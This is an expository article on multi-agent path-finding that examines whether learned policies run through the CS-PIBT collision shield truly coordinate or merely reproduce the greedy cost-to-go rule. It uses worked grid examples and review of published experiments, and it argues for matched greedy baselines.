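# Checking whether a learned multi-agent policy coordinates or only reproduces a greedy rule

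## The path-finding problem, the greedy rule and the collision shield

Multi-agent path-finding (MAPF) is the problem of moving many agents, such as warehouse robots, from their starting places to their goals on a shared map without collisions. Search-based planners do this well. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks that let each agent pick its own next move from what it observes nearby.

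Benchmark scores for these systems often reflect more than the network. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) presents DMM, a network whose agents exchange provisional choices before they move, and reports that it solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks on MovingAI, a standard collection of maps. In those runs, a second program, CS-PIBT, turned the network's output into collision-free moves, and another rule steered the group away from arrangements it had already visited, so the score doesn't show how much the network contributed. The paper also tests the network by itself, without either aid, on another benchmark, POGEMA.

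*Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova et al., 2026) warns that a correcting program can change the ranking of learned methods and mislead readers who do not separate its contribution from the network's. According to *GuardPIBT* (2026), better learned preferences do not necessarily produce better movement, because the underlying program determines the agents' final actions. The same paper describes SILLM, a system for up to 10,000 agents, as a combination of imitation learning, global guidance, communication and CS-PIBT, so a score for SILLM reflects all four together.

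The rule "step towards your goal" may also deserve credit for a good score, though it is easy to overlook. It needs no training, and it can score well when a good program corrects its moves. A network can also learn the rule from data.

### The problem and its measures

In the standard version, the map is a grid and time runs in discrete steps. At every step, each agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits, and all agents act at once. Agents must avoid vertex collisions, in which two agents occupy the same cell at the same time, and edge collisions, in which two neighbouring agents swap cells within one step. An agent may enter a cell in the same step that another agent leaves it, as long as the two do not swap.

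In one-shot MAPF, each agent has a single goal, and an instance counts as solved only when all agents are on their goals at the same time. In lifelong MAPF, an agent gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one, which is closer to how a warehouse runs. One-shot MAPF is harder for learned policies in one respect. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent resting on its goal can block others, so it may have to leave the goal after reaching it.

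Three measures appear in nearly every comparison.

The success rate is the share of one-shot instances in which every agent reaches its goal within the step limit, so it depends on that limit. In the DMM experiments, the limit on POGEMA was 128 steps for most maps and 256 for the largest, while the learned policies had 5,000 steps on MovingAI.

The sum of costs adds up, over all agents, the earliest step at which each one reaches its goal and stays there for good. An agent that arrives at step 5, rests until step 9, then makes way for a neighbour and returns for good at step 12 contributes 12. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Okumura, 2023) instead uses the sum-of-loss, which leaves out steps spent resting on the goal, so the same agent contributes 8. Columns headed "cost" in two papers may therefore contain different quantities.

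Throughput is the measure for lifelong path-finding: the number of goals reached, divided by the number of steps.

### Cost-to-go and the greedy rule

The cost-to-go of a cell is the length of the shortest path from that cell to an agent's goal, ignoring all other agents. Veerapaneni (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Local Policies*, calls it a perfect single-agent heuristic. An agent alone on the map takes an optimal path if it always moves to the neighboring cell with the lowest cost-to-go.

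The rest of this section uses a small example. Three agents, Red, Green and Blue, are on a grid with two rows, three columns and a wall in the lower right corner.

| Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|
| a1: Red | b1: Green | c1: Blue |
| a2: empty | b2: empty | wall |

Red's goal is b2, Green's is c1 and Blue's is a2. To find Red's cost-to-go, a program searches backwards from the goal. It gives b2 the value 0, then gives 1 to its open neighbours, b1 and a2. Any neighbours of those cells that still lack a value, here a1 and c1, get 2. One search fills in the whole map for one goal, and the planner then only looks up the values.

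| Agent (goal) | a1 | b1 | c1 | a2 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (b2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Green (c1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue (a2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Some papers compute distances to the goal with breadth-first search, and others run Dijkstra's algorithm from the goal, which also handles steps with unequal weights. Both methods give the same distances on an ordinary grid.

The greedy rule ranks an agent's actions by the cost-to-go of the cell each one leads to, lowest first. Red ranks b1 and a2 equally (1 each), then waiting (2). Green ranks c1 first (0), then waiting (1), then a1 and b2 (2 each). Blue can only move to b1 (2) or wait (3). The rankings ignore the other agents' positions, so if all three agents take their first choices, Green and Blue try to swap cells, and Red may also collide with Blue at b1.

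### PIBT, step by step

Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT) turns these rankings into a collision-free joint move. It plans one step, the agents carry it out, and it plans the next. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019) introduced PIBT in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, and many of the fastest planners now include it.

Each agent has a priority, which starts as a different fraction between 0 and 1 for each agent. It grows by one at every step the agent spends away from its goal and resets to that fraction when the agent arrives. If Red, Green and Blue start with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and none of them is at its goal, their priorities in the first step are 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1. Red, which has the highest priority, plans first.

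1. Red has a tie between b1 and a2. A random number breaks it; say b1 comes out ahead. Red reserves b1.
2. Green is standing in b1 and has no next cell yet. It inherits Red's priority and must plan immediately. Its best cell is c1, so it reserves c1.
3. Blue is standing in c1 and inherits the priority in turn. It cannot enter b1, which Red has reserved, and it cannot stay in c1, which Green has just reserved. Blue has run out of options. It keeps its present cell and sends back the answer "invalid".
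4. Green gives up c1 and goes down its list. Waiting in b1 fails because Red holds the reservation. Moving to a1 would mean swapping with Red. The last option, b2, is free, so Green reserves it and sends back "valid", and Red's reservation stands.

Red moves to b1, Green moves to b2, and Blue stays in c1. The total cost-to-go of the three agents is 6 both before the step (2 + 1 + 3) and after it (1 + 2 + 3).

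Had the random number favoured a2, Red would have entered an empty cell without pushing anyone. Green would have tried c1, received "invalid" from Blue and waited in b1, leaving a total of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. That looks better, but it is a trap. Red goes on to b2 and rests there, while Green and Blue block each other for good at the mouth of the dead end. After the first draw, by contrast, Red's next move pushes Green on to a2, and Blue gets out. (The guarantee that Okumura and colleagues prove, that every agent reaches its goal at some point, covers maps where every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop. The pair b1 and c1 does not.)

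So tie-breaking matters, and because implementations differ in it, two tables that both list "PIBT" may be using rather different baselines. The original listing breaks ties in favor of an unoccupied cell, which would send Red to a2. *Lightweight and Effective Preference Construction in PIBT for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Okumura and Nagai, 2025) writes the standard ranking as a pair to sort in ascending order, ⟨dist(v, g), ε⟩, where dist(v, g) is the cost-to-go of cell v for goal g and ε is a random number. The paper then adds two tie-breakers before ε, which reduce a PIBT-based planner's sum of costs by around 10 to 20% in crowded one-shot instances.

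The procedure also relies on agents being able to leave a cell in the same step they are pushed. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) deals with robots that must turn on the spot before moving, so a successful push no longer guarantees that the cell will be empty in time.

Green's move matters most for the question of credit. Green went to b2 even though its own ranking put that cell in joint last place, and to anyone watching, it would look as if Green had made way for Red. The priority scheme alone produces this cooperative-looking behaviour, without a network, and it will do so for any ranking of actions a user feeds into it.

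### Learning from an expert planner

A learned policy replaces the greedy ranking with the output of a trained network. For each agent, the network takes an observation, usually a square window of the map around the agent, and returns a probability for each of the four moves and for waiting.

*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) gives its networks four layers of such a window: the obstacles, the other agents, the direction of the goal and the cost-to-go. The cost-to-go of each cell is expressed as its difference from that of the agent's present cell, divided by the width of the view. With a view reaching five cells each way, a neighbouring cell one step nearer the goal gets −0.1. LC-MAPF, the communicating policy of Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, also includes the greedy action in the input, for the agent and its neighbours, along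 with each agent's recent moves. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) supplies the greedy action too. The input to each of these policies therefore either contains the greedy action or allows it to be found with one subtraction.

Many of these policies learn by imitation. A planner that sees the whole map, the expert, solves a large number of instances. Each step of each solution then yields one training example per agent: what the agent could observe, and what the expert had it do. The data for LC-MAPF hold roughly 750 million such pairs. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

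L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ* | oᵢ)

where N is the number of pairs, oᵢ an observation, aᵢ* the expert's action and π_θ(aᵢ* | oᵢ) the probability that the network gives to that action. The loss is zero when the network always gives the expert's action probability 1.

Three planners come up again and again, as experts or as yardsticks:

- EECBS (Explicit Estimation Conflict-Based Search) plans a path for each agent separately, then removes collisions by adding constraints and replanning, and keeps the total cost within a chosen factor of the optimum.
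- LaCAM searches through arrangements of the whole group, with PIBT proposing the next arrangement, and can go back and try another when it gets stuck; its variant LaCAM* keeps improving the solution as time allows.
- Large neighbourhood search, in the form of MAPF-LNS2, repeatedly replans small subsets of the paths that still conflict until no collision remains.

In the three-agent example, an optimal expert finds a three-step plan. First Red goes down to a2, Green down to b2, and Blue comes out to b1. Then the three rotate, with Red moving to b2, Green to b1 and Blue to a1. Finally Green enters c1 and Blue reaches a2. The sum of costs is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. No plan can do better, because Green cannot enter the dead end until the third step, after Blue has come out and cleared b1.

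Now suppose a partly trained network gives these probabilities in the first step, with zero for moves into a wall or off the grid.

| Agent | a1 | b1 | c1 | a2 | b2 | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.10 (wait) | 0.60 | – | 0.30 | – | a2 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.15 (wait) | 0.30 | – | 0.50 | b2 |
| Blue | – | 0.80 | 0.20 (wait) | – | – | b1 |

The loss on these three examples is −(log 0.30 + log 0.50 + log 0.80)/3, or about 0.71 with natural logarithms. Two of the three labels are also first choices of the greedy rule (Red's because of the tie). Only Green's label, stepping down into b2 to let Blue out, differs from the rule's first choice. The loss scores each agent separately and has no term for whether the three choices fit together.

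### The naive shield and CS-PIBT

Actions chosen from a network's probabilities can make agents collide. A collision shield is a layer that changes these actions before the agents carry them out, so that no two agents collide in the next step.

The naive shield makes colliding agents wait. If each agent proposes its most probable action, Red and Blue both head for b1, so the shield stops both and only Green moves. A new wait can cause a new collision, so the check has to repeat. For example, if Red had proposed moving to b1, Green moving to c1 and Blue waiting, the first pass would have stopped Green, and the second would have stopped Red, which was about to enter Green's cell. Veerapaneni and colleagues note that this shield can cause deadlock. If the network keeps ranking b1 first for both Red and Blue, the shield will stop both at every step.

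Descriptions of this shield differ slightly. Veerapaneni and colleagues make all colliding agents wait, while Suzuki and Okumura describe stopping only one, which would let either Red or Blue through. Vyaltsev and colleagues explain in the LC-MAPF paper that POGEMA's simulator also has its own wait rule. A POGEMA result "without collision shielding" therefore still involves something very like a naive shield.

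Veerapaneni and colleagues proposed CS-PIBT, which keeps PIBT's reservations, priority inheritance and backtracking but has each agent try its actions in the policy's order instead of the greedy one. There are two ways to turn the policy's five action probabilities into an order.

Strict ordering tries actions from most to least probable. With the same priorities as before, Red reserves b1 and pushes Green, Green takes b2 at once, and Blue waits because b1 is reserved. Red ends in b1, Green in b2 and Blue in c1. PIBT with the greedy ranking put them in the same cells after the first draw, even though the network ranked Green's actions quite differently from the greedy rule.

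Sampled ordering draws the actions at random without replacement, in proportion to their probabilities. Red tries a2 first with probability 0.30. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, so the full order a2, b1, wait has probability 0.30 × 0.60/0.70, or about 0.26. If Red draws a2 first, Green b2 and Blue b1, all three actions go through and the group makes the expert's opening move. This happens with probability 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12. Strict ordering never produces that move, since Red always tries b1 first and always gets it. The greedy ranking with these priorities doesn't produce it either, because it leads only to the two arrangements worked out above. Veerapaneni and colleagues found that sampling worked clearly better in their tests, and they suspect that trying different actions helps agents stop moving back and forth endlessly.

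Other systems have adopted the scheme with changes. *PRIMAL3* (2026) passes the policy's full list of preferences to PIBT but alters how agents get their initial priorities. In the LC-MAPF experiments, the shield acts only on actions that would collide. The 2024 listing omits a line that any implementation needs. An agent that has tried every option and failed, as Blue did above, must keep its current cell reserved, or another agent may move into it. Veerapaneni's 2026 thesis includes that line.

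### What counts as coordination

The example shows why a good score, or even a video of agents making way for each other, reveals little about the network. For a fair comparison, the greedy rule must run with the same shield, priorities, instances and limits as the policy, and with the same guidance (penalties added to the map to spread traffic out) if the policy uses any. This is the matched greedy baseline. The learned contribution is the policy's score minus the baseline's score. If a shielded policy solves 90 of 100 instances and its matched baseline solves 84, the learned contribution is 6 percentage points, even if the policy far outscores a rival with a naive shield.

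Coordination, in the working sense used from here on, means choices that depend on the other agents and improve the group's result beyond what the matched greedy baseline achieves. Claims about it tend to run together three statements that need separate evidence:

- The policy beats the greedy rule, with everything else held equal.
- The policy's choices depend on the other agents. If someone moves the neighbours but leaves the agent's own cell, its goal and the walls alone, its probabilities change.
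- The policy reaches joint outcomes that the greedy rule does not, such as the opening move in which Green steps down and Blue comes out.

A policy can beat the greedy rule without taking neighbouring agents into account. A network that has learned to keep to one side of every aisle would probably beat it in a busy warehouse, because a fixed traffic pattern eases congestion. Guidance helps PIBT in the same way. A network's preferences can also depend on neighbouring agents without affecting how any agent moves. Perhaps the network in the example put b2 first for Green because Blue was stuck in the dead end, but with strict ordering, that preference changed no agent's move.

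A policy can respond to its neighbours and match the expert agent by agent, yet still fail to produce valid combinations of actions reliably. The DMM paper (Vyaltsev et al.) shows this with two agents that must pass through a corridor one cell wide. One has to go while the other waits, and the expert picks each of the two solutions half the time. A perfectly trained policy therefore gives each agent "go" and "wait" with probability 1/2. If the agents draw separately, half the time they both wait and stall or both go and collide. Three existing policies trained on this corridor, including LC-MAPF, produced valid pairs only about 50% of the time, although all three let their agents communicate. DMM, in which each agent can react to its neighbours' provisional choices over four rounds before committing, reached 94.8%.

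## How a trained policy can end up matching the greedy rule

CS-PIBT differs from PIBT only in the ranking of actions it uses. So if a policy ranks actions by cost-to-go, running it through CS-PIBT gives the same result as PIBT. In that case learning has added nothing, even if the policy solves many instances.

In *Work Smarter Not Harder*, Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that their own model, which outperformed a leading learned policy by a wide margin, had learned the greedy rule. They call this rule a trivial solution that a model could learn, since the usual inputs already include the cost-to-go.

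### What a policy has to reproduce

PIBT works down an agent's whole ranking when cells are taken, so a policy has to reproduce the whole ranking to match it, and not only the first choice. On a grid this is easy. If the cells alternate in colour like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, and with it whether the distance to the goal is odd or even. A move therefore always makes the remaining path one step shorter or one step longer. Waiting leaves it unchanged. The greedy ranking has only three levels:

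1. moves that bring the agent nearer its goal
2. waiting
3. moves that take the agent further away

Any network that can distinguish which moves bring an agent closer to its goal can produce the full greedy ranking, apart from ties. When the agent is already on its goal, waiting ranks first and all the moves tie.

A network can reproduce the greedy ranking with very simple scores. Suppose it gives 2k to each move that leads nearer to the goal, k to waiting and 0 to everything else, then turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Strict ordering by probability then gives the greedy ranking for any positive k, but it breaks ties the same way every time. Tie-breaking affects PIBT's results, so such a policy may score differently from PIBT even though it has learned only the greedy ranking.

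Sampled ordering makes the ties random again. In the three-agent example, Red would try b1 and a2 first equally often. Sampling also sometimes puts an action from a lower level first. With k = 5, Red would try waiting first in about one step out of 300. The match with PIBT becomes exact only as k grows without limit. A policy with softer probabilities behaves like PIBT with added noise, and the noise affects how to interpret the experiment below.

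In his thesis, Veerapaneni describes a family of rankings that connects PIBT and CS-PIBT. It sorts actions by

h(s′) + R(1 − p(a)), lowest first,

where h(s′) is the cost-to-go of the cell that the action leads to, p(a) is the policy's probability for the action, and R is a weight. R = 0 gives PIBT, and as R grows the ranking approaches CS-PIBT with strict ordering. For a policy that has learned the three levels, changing R affects nothing except ties.

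### Why training finds the greedy rule so easily

A good expert takes the greedy step most of the time. Suppose an agent starts d steps from its goal and the expert's plan gets it there in L steps, including W waits and B moves away from the goal. Each wait adds one step to the plan, and each move away adds two, because the agent has to regain the lost distance. So L − d = W + 2B, and the share of steps that depart from the greedy rule, (W + B)/L, is at most 1 − d/L. This limit is one step in six if the expert's paths are 20% longer than the shortest ones, and one in three if they are 50% longer.

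The optimal plan for Red, Green and Blue has eight steps. Seven bring an agent nearer its goal, and the exception is Green's opening move into b2. A network that has learned only "move nearer" fits seven of the eight labels and misses the one that makes the plan work. The cross-entropy loss averages over all labels, so learning the common case reduces it much more than learning the exception.

A trained policy can end up greedy because the expert it imitates is greedy, because it learns only the greedy part of a better expert's behaviour, or because its input contains the greedy action. All three can occur in the same system.

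### A greedy expert

Some training data are already partly greedy. LaCAM, the expert for MAPF-GPT, uses PIBT to generate each next arrangement of the agents. It forces an agent into a particular cell, to get a different result, only when the search returns to an arrangement it has already visited. If PIBT never gets stuck or repeats an arrangement on an instance, LaCAM's first solution is therefore a plain PIBT run. LaCAM* then improves that solution, so how greedy the labels are depends partly on how long it is allowed to run.

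*MAPF-GPT* gave LaCAM, its expert, ten seconds for each of 3.75 million instances. The largest trained model found better solutions than LaCAM on a few of the benchmark's random maps, so the expert's plans are not always close to the best possible. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) also trains its policy, MAGAT+, on solutions from a planner in this family, lacam3. The original MAGAT used a variant of conflict-based search, but the newer paper uses lacam3 because it can produce many solutions with little computation.

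A PIBT run contains moves that the greedy rule ranks low, because agents push each other aside. Which agent pushes which depends on their priorities, and MAPF-GPT's input does not include priorities. The network can learn roughly how often agents give way in situations that look alike, but it can't reliably predict which agent should give way in a particular case. If a user then adds CS-PIBT, the shield supplies its own priorities and pushing, and the whole system may behave very much like PIBT.

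### A strong expert and a limited view

A much better expert does not remove the problem, because the expert plans with the whole map and the network sees only a small part of it. MAPF-GPT's loss is −log p(a*(s) | o), where a*(s) is the expert's action in state s of the whole map and o is one agent's observation. Many states produce the same observation, so the loss is lowest when the network gives each action a probability equal to the share of those states in which the expert chooses it.

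For example, suppose an agent is at the entrance to a long corridor. In 80% of the situations where it would see the same thing, the corridor is clear and the expert sends it in. In the other 20%, another agent is coming the other way, outside the first agent's field of view, and the expert makes the first agent wait. A network trained perfectly to imitate the expert gives entering a probability of 0.8 and waiting 0.2.

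With strict ordering, the agent always tries to enter first, as it would under the greedy rule. With sampled ordering, it tries to wait first a fifth of the time, but at random, so most of its waits happen when no agent is coming. Here the expert coordinates well and the network learns everything it can from its input, yet the result is the greedy rule or a noisier version of it. Communication could help if some neighbour can observe the oncoming agent and pass this on.

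### The greedy action as an input

Designers sometimes give the network the greedy action as an input. Veerapaneni and colleagues gave theirs a list of five ones and zeros, with a one for each action that minimises the cost-to-go, and found this useful. Because the greedy ranking has only three levels, the list contains the whole ranking.

MAPF-GPT's input has a similar marker for the agent itself and for up to 12 visible neighbours. To find out how much each input mattered, *MAPF-GPT* retrained a model with 6 million parameters several times, leaving out one kind of information each time. These are success rates without CS-PIBT:

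| Maps | All inputs | No greedy action | No cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.6% | 97.0% | 25.8% |
| Mazes | 74.6% | 37.6% | 15.1% |
| Warehouse | 94.1% | 87.7% | 11.5% |
| Cities-tiles | 82.0% | 79.1% | 10.2% |
| Puzzles | 94.0% | 92.7% | 52.5% |

The experiment does not separate an agent's own greedy marker from its neighbours' markers, so the fall on Mazes does not prove that the model mostly follows its own marker. That marker is redundant, since the network can work it out from the cost-to-go of the neighbouring cells. The neighbours' markers are not redundant in this way, and they indicate where the greedy rule would take the other agents next, which a coordinating policy would need to know.

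The last column suggests that the policy does more than follow the marker, because the models in that column kept the greedy action and still failed on most maps. The full model probably uses the wider map of distances for more than the next step, for instance to find a way round a blocked cell. That still wouldn't establish coordination, because even a policy that doesn't coordinate needs to know how to reach its goal.

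### The experiment in *Work Smarter Not Harder*

Veerapaneni and colleagues set out to show that imitating a strong planner on a large scale would produce an excellent policy. They called their model SSIL, for "simple and scalable imitation learning". Their expert, EECBS, plans whole paths and does not build on PIBT, so SSIL could not have become greedy by the first route, but it still could have by the other two.

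The study used 27 of the 31 maps in the MovingAI benchmark, 19 for training and 8 only for testing. It added six maps with random obstacles and one small corridor map to the training set. Each instance had between 20 and 1,000 agents, and the expert, EECBS, had two minutes to find a solution within a factor of two of the optimum. For each combination of map and number of agents, the study generated 1, 4, 16 or 128 random sets of starts and goals. The largest dataset held 712,751 examples, each recording the positions of all agents on a map at one step and the expert's action for each agent. Instances that EECBS failed to solve in time were left out, so the data probably underrepresent the most crowded situations, where coordination matters most.

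The model is a graph neural network. Each agent receives a nine-by-nine window of cells with three layers (obstacles, other agents and relative cost-to-go) and the five-number list of greedy actions. It can exchange messages with at most five agents inside its window. Messages pass in three rounds, so information can reach an agent from beyond its own view. Larger windows made performance worse.

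Training took four minutes on the smallest dataset and about half an hour on the largest. Test accuracy was about 89% for every dataset size, though agents waiting on their goals inflate this figure. Training five times longer changed little.

The tests covered more than 3,000 new instances, including new starts and goals on the training maps. The team ran the same trained networks with each of the two shields.

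With the naive shield, SSIL did poorly on most maps, though more data helped on sparse maps and with few agents. With CS-PIBT, the model trained on the smallest dataset had about the same success rate as the one trained on the largest. It far outperformed EPH, a recent policy trained by reinforcement learning, which in most cases failed even with the fewest agents tested. It was roughly level with PIBT and EECBS, and which of the three did best depended on the map. On one empty map, it handled more agents than EECBS, the expert it was trained to imitate.

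The margin over EPH is weak evidence about the network, because EPH was trained only on maps with random obstacles and ran with its own, simpler way of resolving collisions. Outscoring EECBS on one map is not evidence of better coordination, because EECBS has to find a complete plan within two minutes, while a one-step method can start moving immediately without one.

PIBT is the more useful comparison. It ran under the same limits as SSIL (two minutes or three times a reference plan length) and, like SSIL, outperformed earlier learned policies by a wide margin.

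### Evidence that SSIL is greedy

SSIL's success rate rose and fell with PIBT's across the maps. Veerapaneni and colleagues call the correlation strong, and it is the main reason for their suspicion. A greedy policy would certainly produce it, but both systems also resolve collisions with the same one-step procedure and face the same narrow passages and crowds. Maps where this procedure fails would probably lower both success rates even if the network ranked actions quite differently from the greedy rule.

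More surprisingly, SSIL's solutions have higher costs than PIBT's. EECBS's solutions have clearly lower costs than PIBT's, so a network that had learned foresight from EECBS, its expert, should have landed between the two. On this measure the learned contribution is negative, and the network has not shown coordination in the sense used here. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that local information may not support the long-range reasoning behind EECBS's results. They also trained the network on EECBS's solutions to new instances that began from positions SSIL had reached in its own runs, but this did not help much. Adding the other agents' goals to the input did not help either.

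Cost alone can't show that the policy is greedy, though, because any bad policy has high costs. An exact copy of the greedy rule would have matched PIBT's cost, apart from the effect of tie-breaking, so the gap shows that SSIL is not an exact copy.

The small amount of data needed also fits the greedy explanation. A network can learn a three-level ranking quickly, especially when its input already contains the answer. But a network that learned to avoid nearby agents might produce much the same results. SSIL improved with larger datasets under the naive shield, which suggests that the extra data taught it something about avoiding collisions, a skill that CS-PIBT makes largely unnecessary.

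### Evidence that SSIL is more than a copy

Two results show that the expert's behaviour had some influence on the policy. SSIL was trained on EECBS solutions with cost limits of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times the optimum. Tighter limits led to lower-cost solutions from the trained model, with no consistent difference in success rates. With CS-PIBT, more training data also lowered the cost per agent, without a noticeable change in success. A fixed greedy ranking would have the same cost regardless of the training data, so these results rule out the policy being an exact copy of one.

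They do not rule out a noisy greedy rule. Suppose a policy ignores all other agents and has learned only how often the expert, EECBS, moves an agent nearer its goal, makes it wait or moves it away. If the expert's paths are very indirect, the policy might give these choices probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%. With sampled ordering, which the published CS-PIBT procedure uses, an agent with no one in its way gets 0.93 cells nearer its goal per step on average and needs about 108 steps to cover a distance of 100. If a tighter cost limit makes the expert's paths more direct, and the probabilities become 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the same trip takes about 103 steps. The solution cost falls because the labels are better, but the policy has learned nothing about coordination.

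More data could work the same way, by making the estimated probabilities more reliable. This would explain how cost could fall while accuracy stayed at 89%, because accuracy depends only on the most probable action, while sampling uses all five probabilities. Noise in the estimated probabilities could also explain why SSIL's cost is higher than PIBT's.

Veerapaneni and colleagues rightly say only that the model "may not be successfully learning long-horizon coordination", and that its behaviour may be more short-sighted or greedier instead. The results fit a noisy greedy policy, but they also fit a policy that has learned some useful cooperation and loses the benefit through mistakes elsewhere. Total scores can't distinguish these explanations, because different choices can lead to the same success rate.

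### Tests that could decide the question

A simple control would test the noise explanation. A four-connected grid has only 16 patterns of greedy actions (15 combinations of moves that lead nearer to the goal, plus waiting on it). For each pattern, one could count how often EECBS chose each of the five actions in the training data and use those shares as the policy. The resulting table contains no information about other agents. Running it through CS-PIBT with the same sampling as SSIL would show the success rate and cost that the greedy inputs and label frequencies produce without a network.

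If this table matched SSIL, and its cost fell in the same way with better labels, the data-quality result would no longer be evidence of anything beyond greedy behaviour. If SSIL did clearly better, the network must have learned something more, but that might still be a fixed traffic rule. Only a test that moves the neighbouring agents could rule that out.

Examining the steps where EECBS departs from the greedy rule would also help. A policy that has learned to coordinate should depart from it at many of the same steps, and in ways that help the group. On instances that PIBT cannot solve but a better joint plan can, this coordination could improve SSIL's score. The team saw agents block others by resting on their goals or get stuck in bottlenecks, so similar situations may be a good place to look for such instances.

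### The recommendation to compare with PIBT

Veerapaneni and colleagues conclude that any study using CS-PIBT should also report the result of the same shield with greedy actions, which is PIBT. This advice holds whichever explanation is right. They add that a smart shield lets future models focus on longer-range planning, since the shield already handles collisions in the next step.

According to the team, earlier work on learned policies neglected this baseline partly because researchers didn't notice that PIBT can run without a central planner. PIBT only requires communication between agents in conflict. A learned policy with CS-PIBT requires the same communication, so wanting a decentralised method is not a reason to leave PIBT out.

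The advice is still relevant. When Vyaltsev and colleagues tested LC-MAPF with CS-PIBT in 2026, all five systems they ran with the shield were learned policies. Such a comparison can rank the networks, but it doesn't show whether any of them beats the greedy rule. Adding the baseline doesn't have to take much work. The software that runs DMM on graphics processors also runs PIBT, and Vyaltsev and colleagues describe the change as replacing the learned policy with preferences from breadth-first search.

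## Running the greedy rule under the same conditions

Measuring what learning contributes requires running the whole system twice, once with the network's ranking of actions and once with the greedy ranking. Any other difference between the runs also affects the measured contribution.

### Making the swap

A matched baseline replaces only each agent's ordered list of actions, which Suzuki and Okumura call the agent's preference. In the code, a function that sorts the agent's five actions by cost-to-go replaces the network call that returns their probabilities.

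The greedy run keeps any extra mechanisms used with the learned policy. For example, DMM's rule against revisiting arrangements temporarily forbids one of the actions that led to the repeat, so a different move has to be chosen. The greedy run needs this rule too, because the rule can break loops regardless of which ranking led to them.

A quick check is to compare the modified system with a standard implementation of PIBT on a few instances. If their results differ by more than random variation would explain, the swap has changed something besides the ranking.

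### Priorities

The three-agent example shows how much priorities can matter. Red started with the highest priority and Blue with the lowest. Ties were broken in favour of empty cells, as in the original PIBT, so Red moved to a2, and Green and Blue then blocked each other permanently.

Suppose Red and Blue trade starting priorities and everything else stays the same. Blue plans first, reserves b1 and pushes Green. Green cannot stay where it is or swap with Blue, so it must choose between a1 and b2, and it takes b2 because that cell is empty. Red moves down to a2, which completes the same first step as the expert's. In the second step, Blue goes to a1, Green to b1 and Red to b2. In the third, Green enters c1 and Blue reaches a2. The greedy rule produces the optimal plan, with a sum of costs of 8.

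If a team ran its network with the second set of priorities and the greedy baseline with the first, the network would succeed and the baseline would deadlock, even if the network had learned only the greedy rule.

PIBT implementations differ in how they prioritize agents. The original PIBT raises an agent's priority for every step it spends away from its goal, while *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (Yukhnevich and Andreychuk, 2025) orders agents by their distance to the goal. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) tries several orderings in its lifelong experiments because earlier work found that the ordering matters for resolving deadlocks.

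In *PRIMAL3*, the network ranks each agent's actions and also supplies part of each agent's priority. A system like this needs two greedy runs, one with ordinary priorities to show what the network adds in total, and one with the network's priorities to show what its ranking of actions adds.

### Ties and randomness

Okumura and Nagai found that better tie-breaking, without any network, raised PIBT's throughput by at least 40% in a lifelong test with 400 agents on a 32-by-32 map. If a learned system's shield breaks ties this way and the baseline breaks them at random, the difference in throughput can be mistaken for a large benefit from learning.

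Sampled ordering needs its own control, because part of a policy's lead over PIBT could come from the sampling noise. That noise may help agents escape deadlocks, and PIBT has none except in ties.

The softmax version of the greedy rule from the previous section can supply the same noise, with a smaller k adding more. For an agent in the open with two moves that lead nearer, the first action drawn is neither of them about 8% of the time with k = 2, and about 3% with k = 3. A tester can choose k so that the rule draws such actions about as often as the policy departs from its own most probable action. If the noisy greedy rule then scores as well as the policy, the ranking has not improved the score.

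### Guidance

Guidance penalizes some moves, which changes the cost-to-go. The greedy rule must therefore also rank actions by the updated cost-to-go. If only the learned policy uses it, any improvement due to the guidance, which was in place before training, will be wrongly credited to the network.

### Instances, seeds and limits

The learned policy and the greedy rule must run on the same maps, with the same starts and goals. This is harder in lifelong path-finding, because agents may take their goals from a shared queue. An agent that arrives one step earlier in one run then takes a goal that would have gone to another agent, and the agents' goals soon differ between the two runs. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk avoid this by giving each agent a fixed sequence of tasks. With n agents, agent k gets tasks k, k + n, k + 2n and so on.

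Software can also change the instances without anyone noticing. Choe (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* that one system's map loader kept only the largest connected region of each map. On 43 of 128 small random maps, this left some agents outside the usable area. Choe generated connected versions of the maps and ran every method on those.

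Shared seeds let a tester compare the two rankings on each instance, so that a few easy instances don't favour one side. Some luck remains, because once the two rankings lead to different moves, the same random numbers apply to different situations. Each instance therefore needs several runs.

The step limit affects both success rate and throughput. A longer limit helps any method that gets out of jams slowly. If only one of the methods being compared has the longer limit, any improvement from the extra time will look like skill.

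Time limits can completely change how methods rank. In the League of Robot Runners, a lifelong path-finding competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, planners have one second per step, and all agents lose a step for every extra second. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk applied this rule to winPIBT, a variant of PIBT that plans ten steps ahead. It did well on a small map but poorly on the larger ones, where it ran out of time. A test without a time limit compares the quality of the moves. Adding a limit and running every method on the same hardware makes it a comparison of complete systems. Both tests are useful, but their scores shouldn't be compared with each other.

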